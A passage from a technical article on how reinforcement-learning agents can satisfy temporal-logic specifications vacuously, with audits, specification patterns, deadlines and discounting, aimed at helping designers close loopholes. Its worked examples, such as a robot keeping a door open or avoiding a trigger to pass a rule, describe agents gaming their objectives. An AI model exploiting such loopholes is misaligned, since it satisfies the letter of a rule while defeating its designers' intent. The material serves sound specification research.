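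In 3,482 of those places, Bacchiani's screen flagged a collision, where weakening one part gives the same formula as weakening another, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. A further check flagged 1,297 parts that the whole formula cannot do without, such as goal in F goal. The two groups overlap. Only 631 places, about 14%, passed the screen. In Bacchiani's own test worlds, no candidate passed. Bacchiani trained no agents on the 173 specifications, so the audit gives no estimate of how often agents satisfy them vacuously.

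A control experiment confirmed that the method can detect a specification's influence when the comparison is valid. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents on an objective that required a visit to act and 50 on one that prohibited it. Neither objective implies the other, both are fully achievable, and both allow the same task return. Every agent learned its own objective. Bacchiani then used a standard statistical distance to compare how often the two groups occupied each state. The squared distance was 0.618, above the 0.026 threshold for differences due to random seeds alone (p = 0.0005).

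This test is easy to pass, because agents that successfully follow contradictory instructions must behave differently. The control shows that the measurement works, but not how much a clause influences an agent that can satisfy it without exercising it.

### Larger worlds and sampled traces

FrozenLake is the only world in which Bacchiani found equally successful agents whose vacuity depended on the training reward. All the worlds are small enough to list every state in a table, and Bacchiani wrote several of the audited clauses for the study. The results show that vacuous success happens under ordinary training and can be very common, but they don't establish a typical rate for reinforcement learning. No later study appears to have applied the same score to larger agents.

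An engineer can easily estimate the score in a large world by running the policy, keeping the successful traces and checking each one against the strengthened formula. If none of 1,000 independent successes exercised the clause, the true share that do is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The floor and the matched comparison are harder to estimate because both depend on what other policies could do. Bacchiani suggests approximate methods for each. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) derives lower bounds on the number of queries an auditor needs and identifies conditions in which the wide variety of near-optimal policies hinders auditing.

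A pass rate can be misleading when most of the passing traces never trigger the rule. In *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024) studied an agent rewarded for collecting a key, opening a door and reaching treasure. They checked its traces against the rule G(key → F open_door), which was separate from the reward. Early in training, 4 of 25 traces never reached the key, 20 reached it without later opening the door, and 1 did both. Five traces therefore satisfied the rule, four of them vacuously, for a conditional vacuity of 0.8. Later in training, 11 of 25 traces collected the key and then opened the door. The samples are tiny, but they show that conditional vacuity can be high simply because the agent hasn't yet learned the task.

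Vacuous traces can also make up most of a large test run. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports tests of a simulated automatic gearbox, which was an ordinary controller rather than a trained agent. One rule prohibited shifting from second gear to first and back again within 2.5 seconds. In 1,989 of 2,000 traces, the gearbox never shifted from second to first. Two other rules had 1,994 and 1,996 vacuous traces out of 2,000, and a fourth had 97 out of 307.

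The most realistic measurements come from self-driving software. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, tested two pre-trained driving agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, against nine rules based on Virginia's traffic laws. They counted how many rules had their "if" part come true at least once:

| Test method | Rules triggered at least once |
|---|---|
| Random traffic | 2 of 9 |
| Random traffic with ten times as many vehicles | 4 of 9 |
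| Scenes and routes built from each rule | 7 of 9 |

Both agents had the same totals. These totals are closer to a cover property than to conditional vacuity, because one occurrence is enough to count. Even so, a safety report based on random traffic could list nine rules without violations when seven of them had never applied.

Some rules went unused because their triggers were rare in the simulated town, which had few stop signs. Another rule was triggered only if two vehicles arrived at an intersection in the same frame, at 20 frames per second, and no method achieved that. When Saha and colleagues changed "in the next frame" to "eventually", their targeted scenes triggered the rule with both agents.

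The agents' behavior accounted for the rest. Both tend to follow the vehicle ahead instead of overtaking, so rules about overtaking seldom apply to them. Targeted scenes got them to pass a bicycle in the same lane. Saha and colleagues also planned routes that crossed into the opposing lane to test the rule about overtaking there, but both agents still stayed behind.

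## Which property patterns hold when their opening event never occurs?

A driving agent satisfies a rule about overtaking by never overtaking, because the rule starts with an "if". Other formulas contain an "if" that is harder to see, but a designer can find it from the formula's form before training. Only a few forms are common. For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields such as avionics, databases and communication protocols. They matched 511 (92%) to one of eight patterns. Their website, Specification Patterns, lists formulas for each pattern.

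### Patterns and scopes

The simplest patterns are existence (P must occur), absence (P must not occur) and universality (P must hold throughout). Response requires S to follow every P, and precedence allows P only after S. The other three patterns cover counts and longer sequences.

Response was the most common pattern, with 245 specifications. All but four of these applied to the whole trace, so they had roughly the form G(P → F S), like the leak rule. That form made up 43% of the sample. Only 2% had the form F P, which requires P to happen in every trace.

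Each pattern also needs a scope:

- Global: the whole trace.
- Before R: from the start until R first occurs.
- After Q: from the first Q to the end.
- Between Q and R: every stretch that starts with Q and ends with R.
- After Q until R: the same, except that a stretch still counts if R never comes.

Dwyer and colleagues treat a scope as optional, meaning that a rule holds if the events that mark its scope never occur. The example that opens their paper requires an elevator to arrive at a floor at most twice between the time someone calls it there and the time it opens its doors there. An elevator that never opens its doors can therefore pass that floor any number of times without breaking the rule.

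Their counts give a rough idea of how many rules an idle system would satisfy. Judging by pattern and scope, 389 of the 511 matched specifications would hold on a trace where none of their events occur. Not all of these are loopholes. For instance, 41 prohibit something throughout the trace, and a system that never does it is complying.

Scopes other than global also became more common once people had a catalogue to pick from. Among specifications by Dwyer, Avrunin, Corbett and people connected with them, 5% of the 165 written before the catalogue had such a scope, compared with 33% of the 139 written afterwards. These scopes let people describe what they want more precisely, but each adds at least one event whose absence makes the rule hold.

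### Which missing event makes each rule hold

The formulas below come from Specification Patterns, with a missing bracket restored in some of them. The last column lists the events whose absence makes each rule hold, even if the agent never does what the rule is about.

| Rule | Formula | Holds vacuously if |
|---|---|---|
| P occurs | F P | (no such case) |
| P occurs before R | ¬R W (P ∧ ¬R) | R never occurs |
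| P occurs after Q | G¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P) | Q never occurs |
| P occurs between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬R W (P ∧ ¬R))) | Q never occurs, or no R follows it |
| P occurs after Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R))) | Q never occurs |
| P is absent before R | F R → (¬P U R) | R never occurs |
| P is absent after Q | G(Q → G¬P) | Q never occurs |
| P is absent between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)) | Q never occurs, or no R follows it |
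| P is absent after Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)) | Q never occurs |
| S responds to P | G(P → F S) | P never occurs |
| S responds to P after Q | G(Q → G(P → F S)) | Q never occurs, or no P follows it |
| S responds to P between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → ((P → (¬R U (S ∧ ¬R))) U R)) | Q never occurs, no R follows it, or no P comes in between |
| S responds to P after Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → ((P → (¬R U (S ∧ ¬R))) W R)) | Q never occurs, or no P comes within the scope |

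F P is the only rule in the table that cannot be satisfied vacuously. Existence becomes conditional once it has a scope.

The two versions of the existence pattern that involve both Q and R differ only in whether they use the operator W or U. With W, an agent can avoid P by making sure that R never occurs, whereas U requires P to occur once Q has, even if R never does.

Response rules have the most vacuous cases because their scope and trigger are separate conditions. An agent that can't prevent the scope from opening may still be able to avoid the trigger inside it.

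### A robot and a door

Suppose a robot has to move slowly between opening and closing a door, because someone may be standing behind it. The labels open and close are true only at the step when the door opens or closes. The universality pattern with the "between" scope gives:

G((open ∧ ¬close ∧ F close) → (slow U close))

The robot must move slowly from the step when it opens the door until just before the step when it closes the door. But F close is in the "if" part of the formula, so whether this requirement applies when the robot opens the door depends on whether it will close the door later. If it never does, it can move at any speed.

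*PROPEL* (Smith, Avrunin and colleagues, 2001) describes "between" as a look-back scope, because a violation counts only once the closing event arrives. This gives a trained agent an incentive to prevent the closing event. Suppose the robot tries to move slowly but has a 0.1 probability of lurching while the door is open. If it always closes the door, its satisfaction probability is 0.9. If it never closes the door, the probability is 1. It can also reach 1 by closing the door after a smooth passage and leaving it open after a lurch, so the episodes that the designer wanted to penalise count as satisfying the property.

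The scope "after open until close" restores the duty:

G((open ∧ ¬close) → (slow W close))

Now a lurch breaks the rule whether or not the robot closes the door afterwards, so every policy that opens the door scores at most 0.9 in this example. The change of scope removes the incentive to leave the door open, but the best-scoring policy is now never to open it, which still scores 1.

The designer might instead keep "between" and add F close as a separate requirement. If the door starts out closed, the robot then has to open and close it at least once. The table compares these rules, along with a version of "after open until close" that uses U instead of W.

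| What the robot does | Between | Between, and F close | After open until close (W) | After open until close (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the door | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Opens it, speeds, never closes it | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Opens it, stays slow, never closes it | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Opens it, speeds, closes it | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Opens it, stays slow, closes it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
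| Does that, then reopens it and speeds | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The last row shows the weakness of F close, which a single closing satisfies. The robot can then reopen the door and leave it open. "Between" does not restrict the robot after this second opening because no closing follows it. A robot could therefore open and close the door once just to satisfy F close, then reopen it and do its work at full speed.

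To make the robot close the door after every opening, the designer can add G(open → F close) instead. This guarantees the F close condition at each opening, so it no longer needs to be in the "if" part, and the combined rule simplifies to:

G((open ∧ ¬close) → (slow U close))

This is the rule in the last column. A robot can no longer pass by leaving the door open, but it can pass by never opening the door, which F close did not allow.

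The choice of labels also matters. If the designer used a label for the door being closed, rather than for the act of closing it, F closed would be true at the first step, before the robot had done anything.

None of these rules requires the robot to go through the door. A robot standing still in an open doorway presumably satisfies all the "slow" conditions, and only a separate rule requiring progress would require it to reach the other side.

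### Repairs, and who controls the event

A designer who finds one of these loopholes can change the scope, replace W with U, require the opening event or require the closing event. Which fix works depends on whether the agent, the environment or another person controls the event.

Changing "between" to "after … until" is usually the safest repair for universality and absence. The agent no longer benefits from withholding the closing event, and it can comply even if it doesn't control that event, since a robot can stay slow for as long as the door is open. The drawback is that if nobody closes the door, the robot has to stay slow for the rest of the episode. For existence, the same change can be less fair, because the agent must do P before R occurs. If someone else controls R and R can occur one step after Q, the agent may fail without having had a chance to do P.

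Replacing W with U requires the event to the right of the operator to eventually happen, so the designer needs to check which event that is. In slow U close, it is the closing of the door. In the formula for "P occurs before R", it is P. For example, a robot told to dock before it shuts down can satisfy the W version without docking if it never shuts down. The U version requires it to dock even if it never shuts down.

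The change to U makes sense if the agent can bring about the required event itself or if the environment reliably produces it. Otherwise, the change penalises the agent for someone else's behaviour. Suppose a colleague props the door open in one out of five episodes and the robot can't move them. Even a robot that never lurches would then score only 0.8 for opening the door, compared with 1 for leaving it alone, so the change would bring back the incentive to avoid the door.

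To block that route, the designer can add F open. This assumes that the robot can open the door and should do so in every episode. If only visitors open the door, F open fails in every episode without a visitor, no matter what the robot does. If the robot can open the door, F open gives it an incentive to do so even when nobody needs to go through.

Adding a closing requirement assumes that the agent can close the door before the episode ends. In an episode of fixed length, G(open → F close) also discourages the robot from opening the door near the end, when it may not have time to close it. Requiring both F open and the U version rules out every row of the table except the one where the robot opens the door, stays slow and closes it.

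### Tools that ask the question

A designer may not notice that a formula leaves the opening event optional. For response rules, PROPEL, a tool from the University of Massachusetts, prompts the designer to specify whether that event must occur. When Smith and colleagues tried to formalise real requirements, they found that the original patterns hid distinctions that mattered. They therefore turned four of the eight patterns (response, precedence, existence and absence) into templates, all with explicit choices except absence.

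The response template has six yes-or-no options, which give 64 versions of a simple sentence like "After the elevator button is pushed, the elevator closes its doors." The options determine details such as whether other events may occur between the push and the closing, and whether the doors may close before anyone has pushed the button. The Nullity option determines whether the trigger must ever occur, and the specifier sets it by choosing between sentences such as "Action must occur at least once" and "Action may occur zero times."

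PROPEL also displays the rule as an automaton, in which Nullity determines whether the starting state accepts. In the leak automaton described earlier, it does. If a designer specified in PROPEL that a leak must occur, the automaton would need an extra starting state that doesn't accept, and an episode without a registered leak would fail.

In Smith and colleagues' elevator example, the property holds even if nobody pushes the button. That is sensible because passengers control the button, and an elevator shouldn't violate the property just because nobody called it. For a reinforcement learning agent, whether the property should hold when the opening event never occurs also depends on who controls that event, but PROPEL has no option for recording this.

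Nullity applies within the scope. With the scope "before R", for example, if R occurs before any trigger, the rule holds only if the specifier allowed zero triggers. But in the 2001 version of PROPEL, the only choice about the scope itself is whether it can repeat. A specifier could require a leak to occur after the shift opens, but would have no option to set whether the shift must open.

A later extension, the "unless" clause, gives rules another way to hold. Phan, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) added it in *Considering the Exceptional* after working on hospital procedures. One of their rules requires staff to resume an interrupted blood transfusion unless the physician cancels the order. In the automaton, a cancellation leads to an accepting state. Phan and colleagues point out that a system might pass only because every trace ends in that state, and they leave handling this problem during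 verification to future work.

PROPEL requires the specifier to decide whether an exception counts anywhere in the trace or only within the scope, and whether it still counts after a violation. These choices would matter a lot for an agent that can cause the exception. Suppose the door rule had the clause "unless the alarm sounds" and an alarm counted at any time. A robot that lurched through the doorway could then satisfy the rule by setting off the alarm afterward. If the exception had to come before any violation, the robot could still set off the alarm in advance, but an alarm after an accidental lurch wouldn't count.

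It is unclear how much these prompts help. Phan and colleagues don't know whether the medical experts would have thought of the missing exceptions if PROPEL had asked about them. Dwyer and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that patterns make specifications more accurate.

### Patterns for robot missions

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 patterns derived from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. Its movement patterns are unconditional. "Visit" requires F l for each location l, and "patrolling" requires G F l, so the robot must keep returning to each location. The reaction patterns are conditional. "Delayed reaction" is G(p₁ → F p₂), the same formula as the response pattern, and it holds if the stimulus p₁ never occurs.

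Menghi and colleagues also classified 1,216 formulas from an existing collection of robot controllers. By their counts, 922 (76%) involved a reaction of some kind, while only 70 involved a visit. A reaction to a person or a fire is often harmless if it is never triggered, since the robot doesn't control whether a fire starts. But the catalogue also allows the stimulus to be the robot's own location or action. A robot told to perform an action whenever it reaches a certain room can avoid the action by staying out.

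In practice, missions often include a requirement that takes the robot to the stimulus. Menghi and colleagues worked out five scenarios with two robotics companies, and all five combine a movement pattern with a reaction. In one, a supermarket robot patrols four locations in order and must help anyone it finds restocking water at the fourth. The patrol requirement prevents the robot from avoiding the fourth location, and the robot doesn't control whether a person is there. This makes the helping clause relevant without requiring a person to be present in every episode. It works only because the patrol route passes through the place where the stimulus can occur, which was not true of the goal in FrozenLake.

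Two of the robotic patterns use U where a designer might expect W. "Wait" is l U p, which requires a robot to stay at location l until p happens. If p is a signal from a person and the signal never comes, the robot fails its mission even if it keeps waiting at l. "Past avoidance" is (¬l) U p, which keeps the robot out of l until p has happened. The precedence pattern of Dwyer and colleagues expresses nearly the same idea with W. If a robot is told to disinfect itself before entering a ward, it can satisfy the W version by never entering, but the U version requires it to disinfect itself even if it has no reason to enter.

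Plain English often doesn't settle such choices. Two of the researchers independently translated 436 written mission requirements into patterns. Among the requirements that both could express and considered clear, they chose the same patterns for 112 and different ones for 156.

### Activation in process mining

Process mining compares records of real procedures, such as hospital treatments, with rules about how they should go. Many of these rules are written in Declare, a language in which each rule has an explicit trigger, whose occurrence is called an activation. The activation need not be the earlier event. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) gives the example of a precedence rule under which b may occur only after a. Here b is the activation, because its occurrence requires an earlier a. If an agent needs permission before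 entering a room, it can leave the rule inactive by never entering.

Declare tools can evaluate each activation separately instead of producing one result per trace. The same trace can fulfil a response rule at one activation and violate it at the next, as *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) illustrates. In *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications*, Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues (2023) classify a rule as satisfied or violated at an event that activates it, and unaffected at any other event. They also measure a rule's confidence, the probability that its requirement holds given that the rule is active.

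Confidence is undefined if a rule never becomes active, because the calculation would divide by zero. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes two similar measures, the share of activations that fulfil a rule and the share that violate it. Both are set to 0 when there are no activations.

The waiting maintenance robot has a satisfaction probability of 1, but under these conventions its confidence on the leak rule is undefined and its fulfilment share is 0. A designer could therefore spot its vacuous success in a report of either confidence or fulfilment share.

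The result depends on the designer naming the right activation, though. Cecconi and colleagues point out that their approach doesn't solve the vacuity problem, since the activating condition can itself be trivial. For example, if a designer made every step activate the rule and used "if leak then F fix" as the requirement, the waiting robot would satisfy it at every step and have a confidence of 1.

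Averages over several rules can also mislead. Cecconi and colleagues describe one rule that is activated 100 times without a violation and another that is activated twice, with one violation. The average confidence of the two rules is 75%, although only one of the 102 activations led to a violation. For a trained agent, the number of activations for each clause is more informative than either figure because it shows which clauses the agent rarely activated.

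Even with the right activation, confidence is 0.9 for both the robot that inspects and the one that loosens the valve, because each repairs 90% of the leaks that register.

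## Do progress obligations, deadlines and counts stop postponement?

The simplest fix for the waiting robot is to add F inspect to its specification. A robot that only waits then fails every episode and scores 0, while one that inspects still scores 0.97. This works because inspecting is the step the robot was avoiding. If an agent can meet a progress obligation without going near the trigger, as it could in FrozenLake, the conditional clause stays untested.

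The formula F inspect requires the robot to inspect eventually, but doesn't specify when. Suppose a policy inspects with probability 0.01 at each step of an endless run. The probability that it still hasn't inspected after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the policy satisfies F inspect with probability 1. It takes 100 steps on average, yet a policy that inspects immediately has no higher probability of satisfying the formula. If the robot must inspect before a 20-step episode ends, the slow policy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18.

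For tasks that never finish, designers often write GF service, which requires another service after every point in the run. This rules out stopping permanently, but the gaps between services can be any length and keep growing.

In episodes that end, GF service no longer requires repeated service. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that GF p holds on a finite trace exactly when p is true at the last step. In a 20-step episode, a robot that services the machine only at step 20 therefore passes, while one that services it at every step except the last fails.

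### Putting a number on "eventually"

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to temporal operators. F≤k p means that p holds now or within the next k steps. In discrete time, this is only shorthand, as Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi note in *From Liveness to Promptness*. For example, F≤2 p stands for p ∨ X(p ∨ X p).

With a deadline of three steps, the leak rule becomes G(leak → F≤3 fix). Its automaton needs a countdown:

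| Current state | Next step includes fix | Next step has no fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Nothing owed | 3 steps left if there is a leak, otherwise nothing owed |
| 3 steps left | Nothing owed | 2 steps left |
| 2 steps left | Nothing owed | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | Nothing owed | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

A second leak doesn't restart the countdown, because a repair that meets the earlier deadline covers both leaks. A deadline of k steps therefore needs k + 2 states, while the original rule needs two.

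When a specification has several rules, the number of state combinations multiplies. Three independent rules without deadlines need 2³ = 8 combinations. If each rule has a 10-step deadline, there are 11³ = 1,331 combinations in which nothing has failed yet. If every leak needs its own repair, the automaton has to track when each outstanding leak registered, which can take 2ᵏ states for a single rule. An agent that learns from a table has to learn a separate value for each combination in each state of the environment. The growth matters less for a neural network, which can take the countdowns as numerical inputs.

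The designer also has to decide what happens if the episode ends during a countdown. Under the finite-trace semantics used so far, X is false at the last step, so an unfinished obligation fails. But an engineer who counts only a missed deadline as a violation might make every state except "failed" accepting. Then the robot can inspect at step 20, register a leak and end the episode with three steps left in the countdown. It satisfies both F inspect and the repair rule with probability 1 without repairing anything.

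### Leaving the number open

Designers often don't know the right deadline. Kupferman and colleagues observe that it may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, and that a large deadline makes the automaton large too. Designers instead write F p and think of it as "within some reasonable time". Several logics are meant to capture this reading. Parametric temporal logic replaces the number with a variable, as in F≤x p, and designers then check whether some value of x works for the whole system.

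Kupferman and colleagues propose a simpler version called Prompt-LTL, with a "prompt eventually" operator. A system satisfies a Prompt-LTL formula if a single bound k works for every trace. To show how this differs from ordinary "eventually", they describe a system that starts in a state where q is true, can stay there for any length of time, then passes through one state where q is false and ends in a state where q is true forever. On every trace, q eventually becomes true for good. But a trace that stays in the first state for k steps before leaving takes more than k steps to reach that point, so no single bound covers all traces. Checking a system against a Prompt-LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary linear temporal logic.

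Alur and Henzinger (1994) had earlier applied a similar idea to repeated events in *Finitary Fairness*. Their finitary version of GF service requires that, for some number k that need not be specified, every stretch of k steps contains a service. A robot that leaves gaps of one step, then two, then three, and so on between services satisfies GF service but not the finitary version. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in Omega Regular Games*, describe the same condition for responses, where the bound on response times may be arbitrarily large but must exist.

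These logics were designed for verifying systems, and they help much less with training an agent. Finitary fairness doesn't change one-off goals, because the finitary version of F p is F p itself, as Alur and Henzinger show. Prompt-LTL has no effect on a single trace either. If the robot inspects at step 900, 900 is a bound for that trace. In a 20-step episode, the bound is never more than 20. A reward computed from one episode at a time therefore can't distinguish a prompt policy from a slow one.

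On infinite runs the opposite problem appears, because policies that act at random usually have no bound on the wait between actions. Alur and Henzinger give the example of a scheduler that tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between two processes. With probability 1, each process gets infinitely many turns and the waits between its turns have no upper limit. So a policy that acts with probability 0.5 at each step fails the finitary version of GF act with probability 1, as does a policy that acts with probability 0.01, even though the first acts fifty times as often.

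Promptness can also be outside the agent's control. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) notes that a process generally can't guarantee promptness if a scheduler can delay it without limit. A robot that has to wait for other robots to clear a corridor is in a similar position. For most training problems, then, the designer has to choose a numerical deadline and check that the agent can meet it.

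### At least n in every k steps

A designer who wants steady work can require a count, such as at least three services in every ten steps. If the requirement is n services over the whole episode, the automaton needs only n + 1 states, but the agent can leave all the work until the end. To check for n services in every k steps, the automaton has to track how long ago each of the last n services took place.

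| Requirement | States, not counting failure |
|---|---|
| At least 3 in the episode | 4 |
| At least 1 in every 10 steps | 10 |
| At least 3 in every 10 steps | 120 |
| At least 5 in every 20 steps | 15,504 |

Even then, the services can come in bursts. A robot that repeatedly performs three services in a row and then rests for seven steps completes three services in every stretch of ten steps.

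Window objectives are closely related, and researchers have studied them in more depth. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013) introduced them because an average over an infinite run doesn't limit how long a stretch of low payoffs can last. Suppose each service has a payoff of 1 and every other step has a payoff of 0. A window opens at each step and closes once the average payoff since it opened reaches a threshold. The objective requires every window to close within a fixed number of steps.

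To approximate "at least n in every k steps", a designer can set the window objective's threshold to n/k and its limit to k steps. Any run that meets the count also meets this objective, but the reverse isn't true. For example, suppose the requirement is two services in every four steps, and a robot repeats the pattern idle, serve, idle, idle, serve, serve. Every window reaches an average of one half within four steps, yet the first four steps contain only one service. This is possible because a window closes once its average reaches the threshold, so any steps left before the limit don't count towards it.

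*Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) brought window objectives to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. It reports that two-player games with fixed-window average-payoff objectives can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the window. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies policies that combine guarantees on every run with guarantees that hold with probability 1. The difference matters in a random environment, because an agent that meets a count with probability 1 may still miss it on some possible run. Both papers also cover a "bounded" variant that accepts any finite window length, which leaves the number open as Prompt-LTL does.

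None of this prevents an agent from meeting a required count with trivial instances. Suppose a building has three pipes, each with a 0.1 probability of a hidden leak, and the robot now has enough parts to attempt one repair per leak. Repairs succeed with probability 0.9, as before. The designer requires at least three inspections per episode, hoping that the robot will check every pipe.

If the robot inspects three different pipes, it satisfies the specification with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97. If it inspects the same pipe three times, the probability is 0.99, because it runs the risk of finding a leak only once. The count therefore rewards the less useful policy. To prevent this, the designer can give each pipe its own label and require F inspect_A ∧ F inspect_B ∧ F inspect_C. That works for three known pipes, but the automaton has to track which pipes the robot has already inspected,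 and the number of combinations doubles with each additional pipe.

### Discounting time instead of setting a deadline

With a 20-step deadline, an agent gets full credit for acting at step 20 and none for acting at step 21. Discounting makes credit decline gradually, but whether it discourages delay depends on what the designer discounts.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses operators that expire at random. At each step, "eventually p" has a small fixed probability of expiring, and the agent fails if that happens before p becomes true. The agent doesn't know when the operator will expire, so it tends to act quickly. Because the probability is fixed, the specification needs no countdown. In one example, an agent on a 25-cell grid must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell. Combining the grid with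 the specification gives 98 states.

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) introduced discounted temporal logic, which replaces pass or fail with a score between 0 and 1. In the version that Alur, Bastani and colleagues use for reinforcement learning, F p ("eventually p") scores λⁿ if p first becomes true after n steps, where λ is a discount factor below 1. For a single "eventually", the average score is the same as for an operator that expires with probability 1 − λ at each step.

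*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) uses an automaton that accepts an endless run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. The agent earns a reward at each visit. Eventual discounting shrinks that reward only after each visit, rather than at every time step as ordinary discounting would, so the time between visits doesn't affect the agent's return.

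The table compares these methods for F act with a discount factor of 0.95, which is equivalent to a 5% chance of expiry per step. For eventual discounting, it shows the return as a share of the maximum.

| Policy | F act, endless run | Deadline of 20 steps | Expiring or discounted F | Eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act at step 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
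| Act at step 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Act with probability 0.01 at each step | 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eventual discounting leaves the agent indifferent to delay. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) make this point about F a in *DeepLTL*, and it also holds for GF service. A robot that services a machine every second step and one that does so every million steps both collect 1 + γ + γ² + …, where γ is the discount applied after each visit. This indifference is exact only on endless runs. If training cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps, the slower robot makes fewer visits and collects less reward.

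Voloshin and colleagues chose this indifference deliberately, because ordinary discounting can lead an agent to gamble. In their example, action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. Only A satisfies the specification with certainty. Under ordinary discounting, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers B whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). With γ close to 1, it prefers B even if B fails almost half the time.

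Under eventual discounting, the best-scoring policy's probability of satisfying the specification is at most 2 log(1/γ) × O below the highest achievable, where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that fail. If γ is 0.99 and O is 5, the gap is at most about 0.10. If O is finite, a designer who cares only about eventual success can shrink this gap by bringing γ closer to 1. Designing for speed requires accepting some loss of reliability or adding a deadline.

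Discounting also weakens safety requirements. Alur, Bastani and colleagues score G p at 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps, so later violations score higher. With λ = 0.95, a robot that enters a forbidden area after 60 steps still scores 0.95 for "never enter the forbidden area". The expiring operators also weaken safety requirements, because an "always" that expires before any violation counts as satisfied.

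Combining the two kinds of requirement can make delay optimal. Suppose a robot must stay off a wet floor but also reach a charger that stands on it. In ordinary logic, no policy satisfies both requirements. In discounted logic, the score for "both" is the lower of the two scores. Waiting raises the safety score and lowers the charging score, so the best policy stays off the wet floor until the two scores are about equal, then goes to the charger. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, this happens after about 69 steps. Alur, Bastani and colleagues use a two-state example with the same structure. They also prove that when different operators have different discount factors, the optimal policy may need unlimited memory.

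### What an agent can be sure of learning

Deadlines can also make it possible to guarantee that learning works. Such a guarantee means that an algorithm will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of interactions, without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that this is possible only for formulas whose truth is always decided within some fixed number of steps, such as "p is true now and at the next step". F goal and G ¬hazard both fall outside this class.

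Their argument for F goal uses two environments. In one, action 1 has a tiny probability p of leading to the goal and action 2 has the same probability of leading to a trap. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent can only guess which action is right until it sees one of these rare transitions. Always choosing the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while always choosing the wrong one never reaches it. After N interactions, the probability that the agent has seen a rare transition is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is as small as you like for any N if p is small enough. With a million interactions and p equal to one in a hundred million, this bound is about 1%.

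A 20-step limit removes the difficulty by making both actions almost equally bad. When p is that small, even the right action has only about a one-in-five-million chance of reaching the goal within 20 steps, so either action is "nearly optimal". The guarantee means only that the agent's score is close to the best achievable, even if that is close to zero.

The limit has to apply to the whole run. "Service the machine at least once in every ten steps, forever" sets a deadline for each service, but no finite stretch of the run can show that the robot will keep meeting it. So this requirement is outside the learnable class, and so is G(leak → F≤3 fix) on an endless run. Both become learnable in episodes of fixed length, because any formula can be evaluated by the end of the episode.

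Discounting can also provide a guarantee, because it gives events far in the future little effect on the score. Alur, Bastani and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm with this kind of guarantee exists for discounted temporal logic. Littman and colleagues introduced expiring operators for a similar reason. These operators keep small errors in estimated transition probabilities from causing large errors in the satisfaction probability.

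F goal can still work in practice, since the impossibility result is about the worst case. Alur, Bastani and colleagues note that guarantees become possible again if the algorithm knows, for instance, the smallest nonzero transition probability. The result is a reason to prefer a version with a deadline, but probably a weaker one than the time the agent might waste without it.

### Speed in trained agents

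The clearest measurements of speed come from DeepLTL. Jackermeier and Abate discounted every time step because they considered efficiency important in practice, though they knew this might slightly reduce the satisfaction probability. They train a single neural network to reach some labels while avoiding others. When the agent receives a new formula, it lists the satisfying routes through the formula's automaton and follows the one with the highest estimated value.

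They tested the agent on 16 finite tasks in three simulated worlds and compared it with two earlier methods, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL. Each method had five training runs, with 500 test episodes per run. Here are three of the tasks, with the success rate and the average number of steps to finish:

| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, a grid of letters | 75%, 29 steps | 94%, 15 steps | 100%, 10 steps |
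| ZoneEnv, a robot among coloured zones | 60%, 424 steps | 85%, 452 steps | 92%, 303 steps |
| FlatWorld, overlapping coloured regions | 56%, 49 steps | 64%, 18 steps | 100%, 37 steps |

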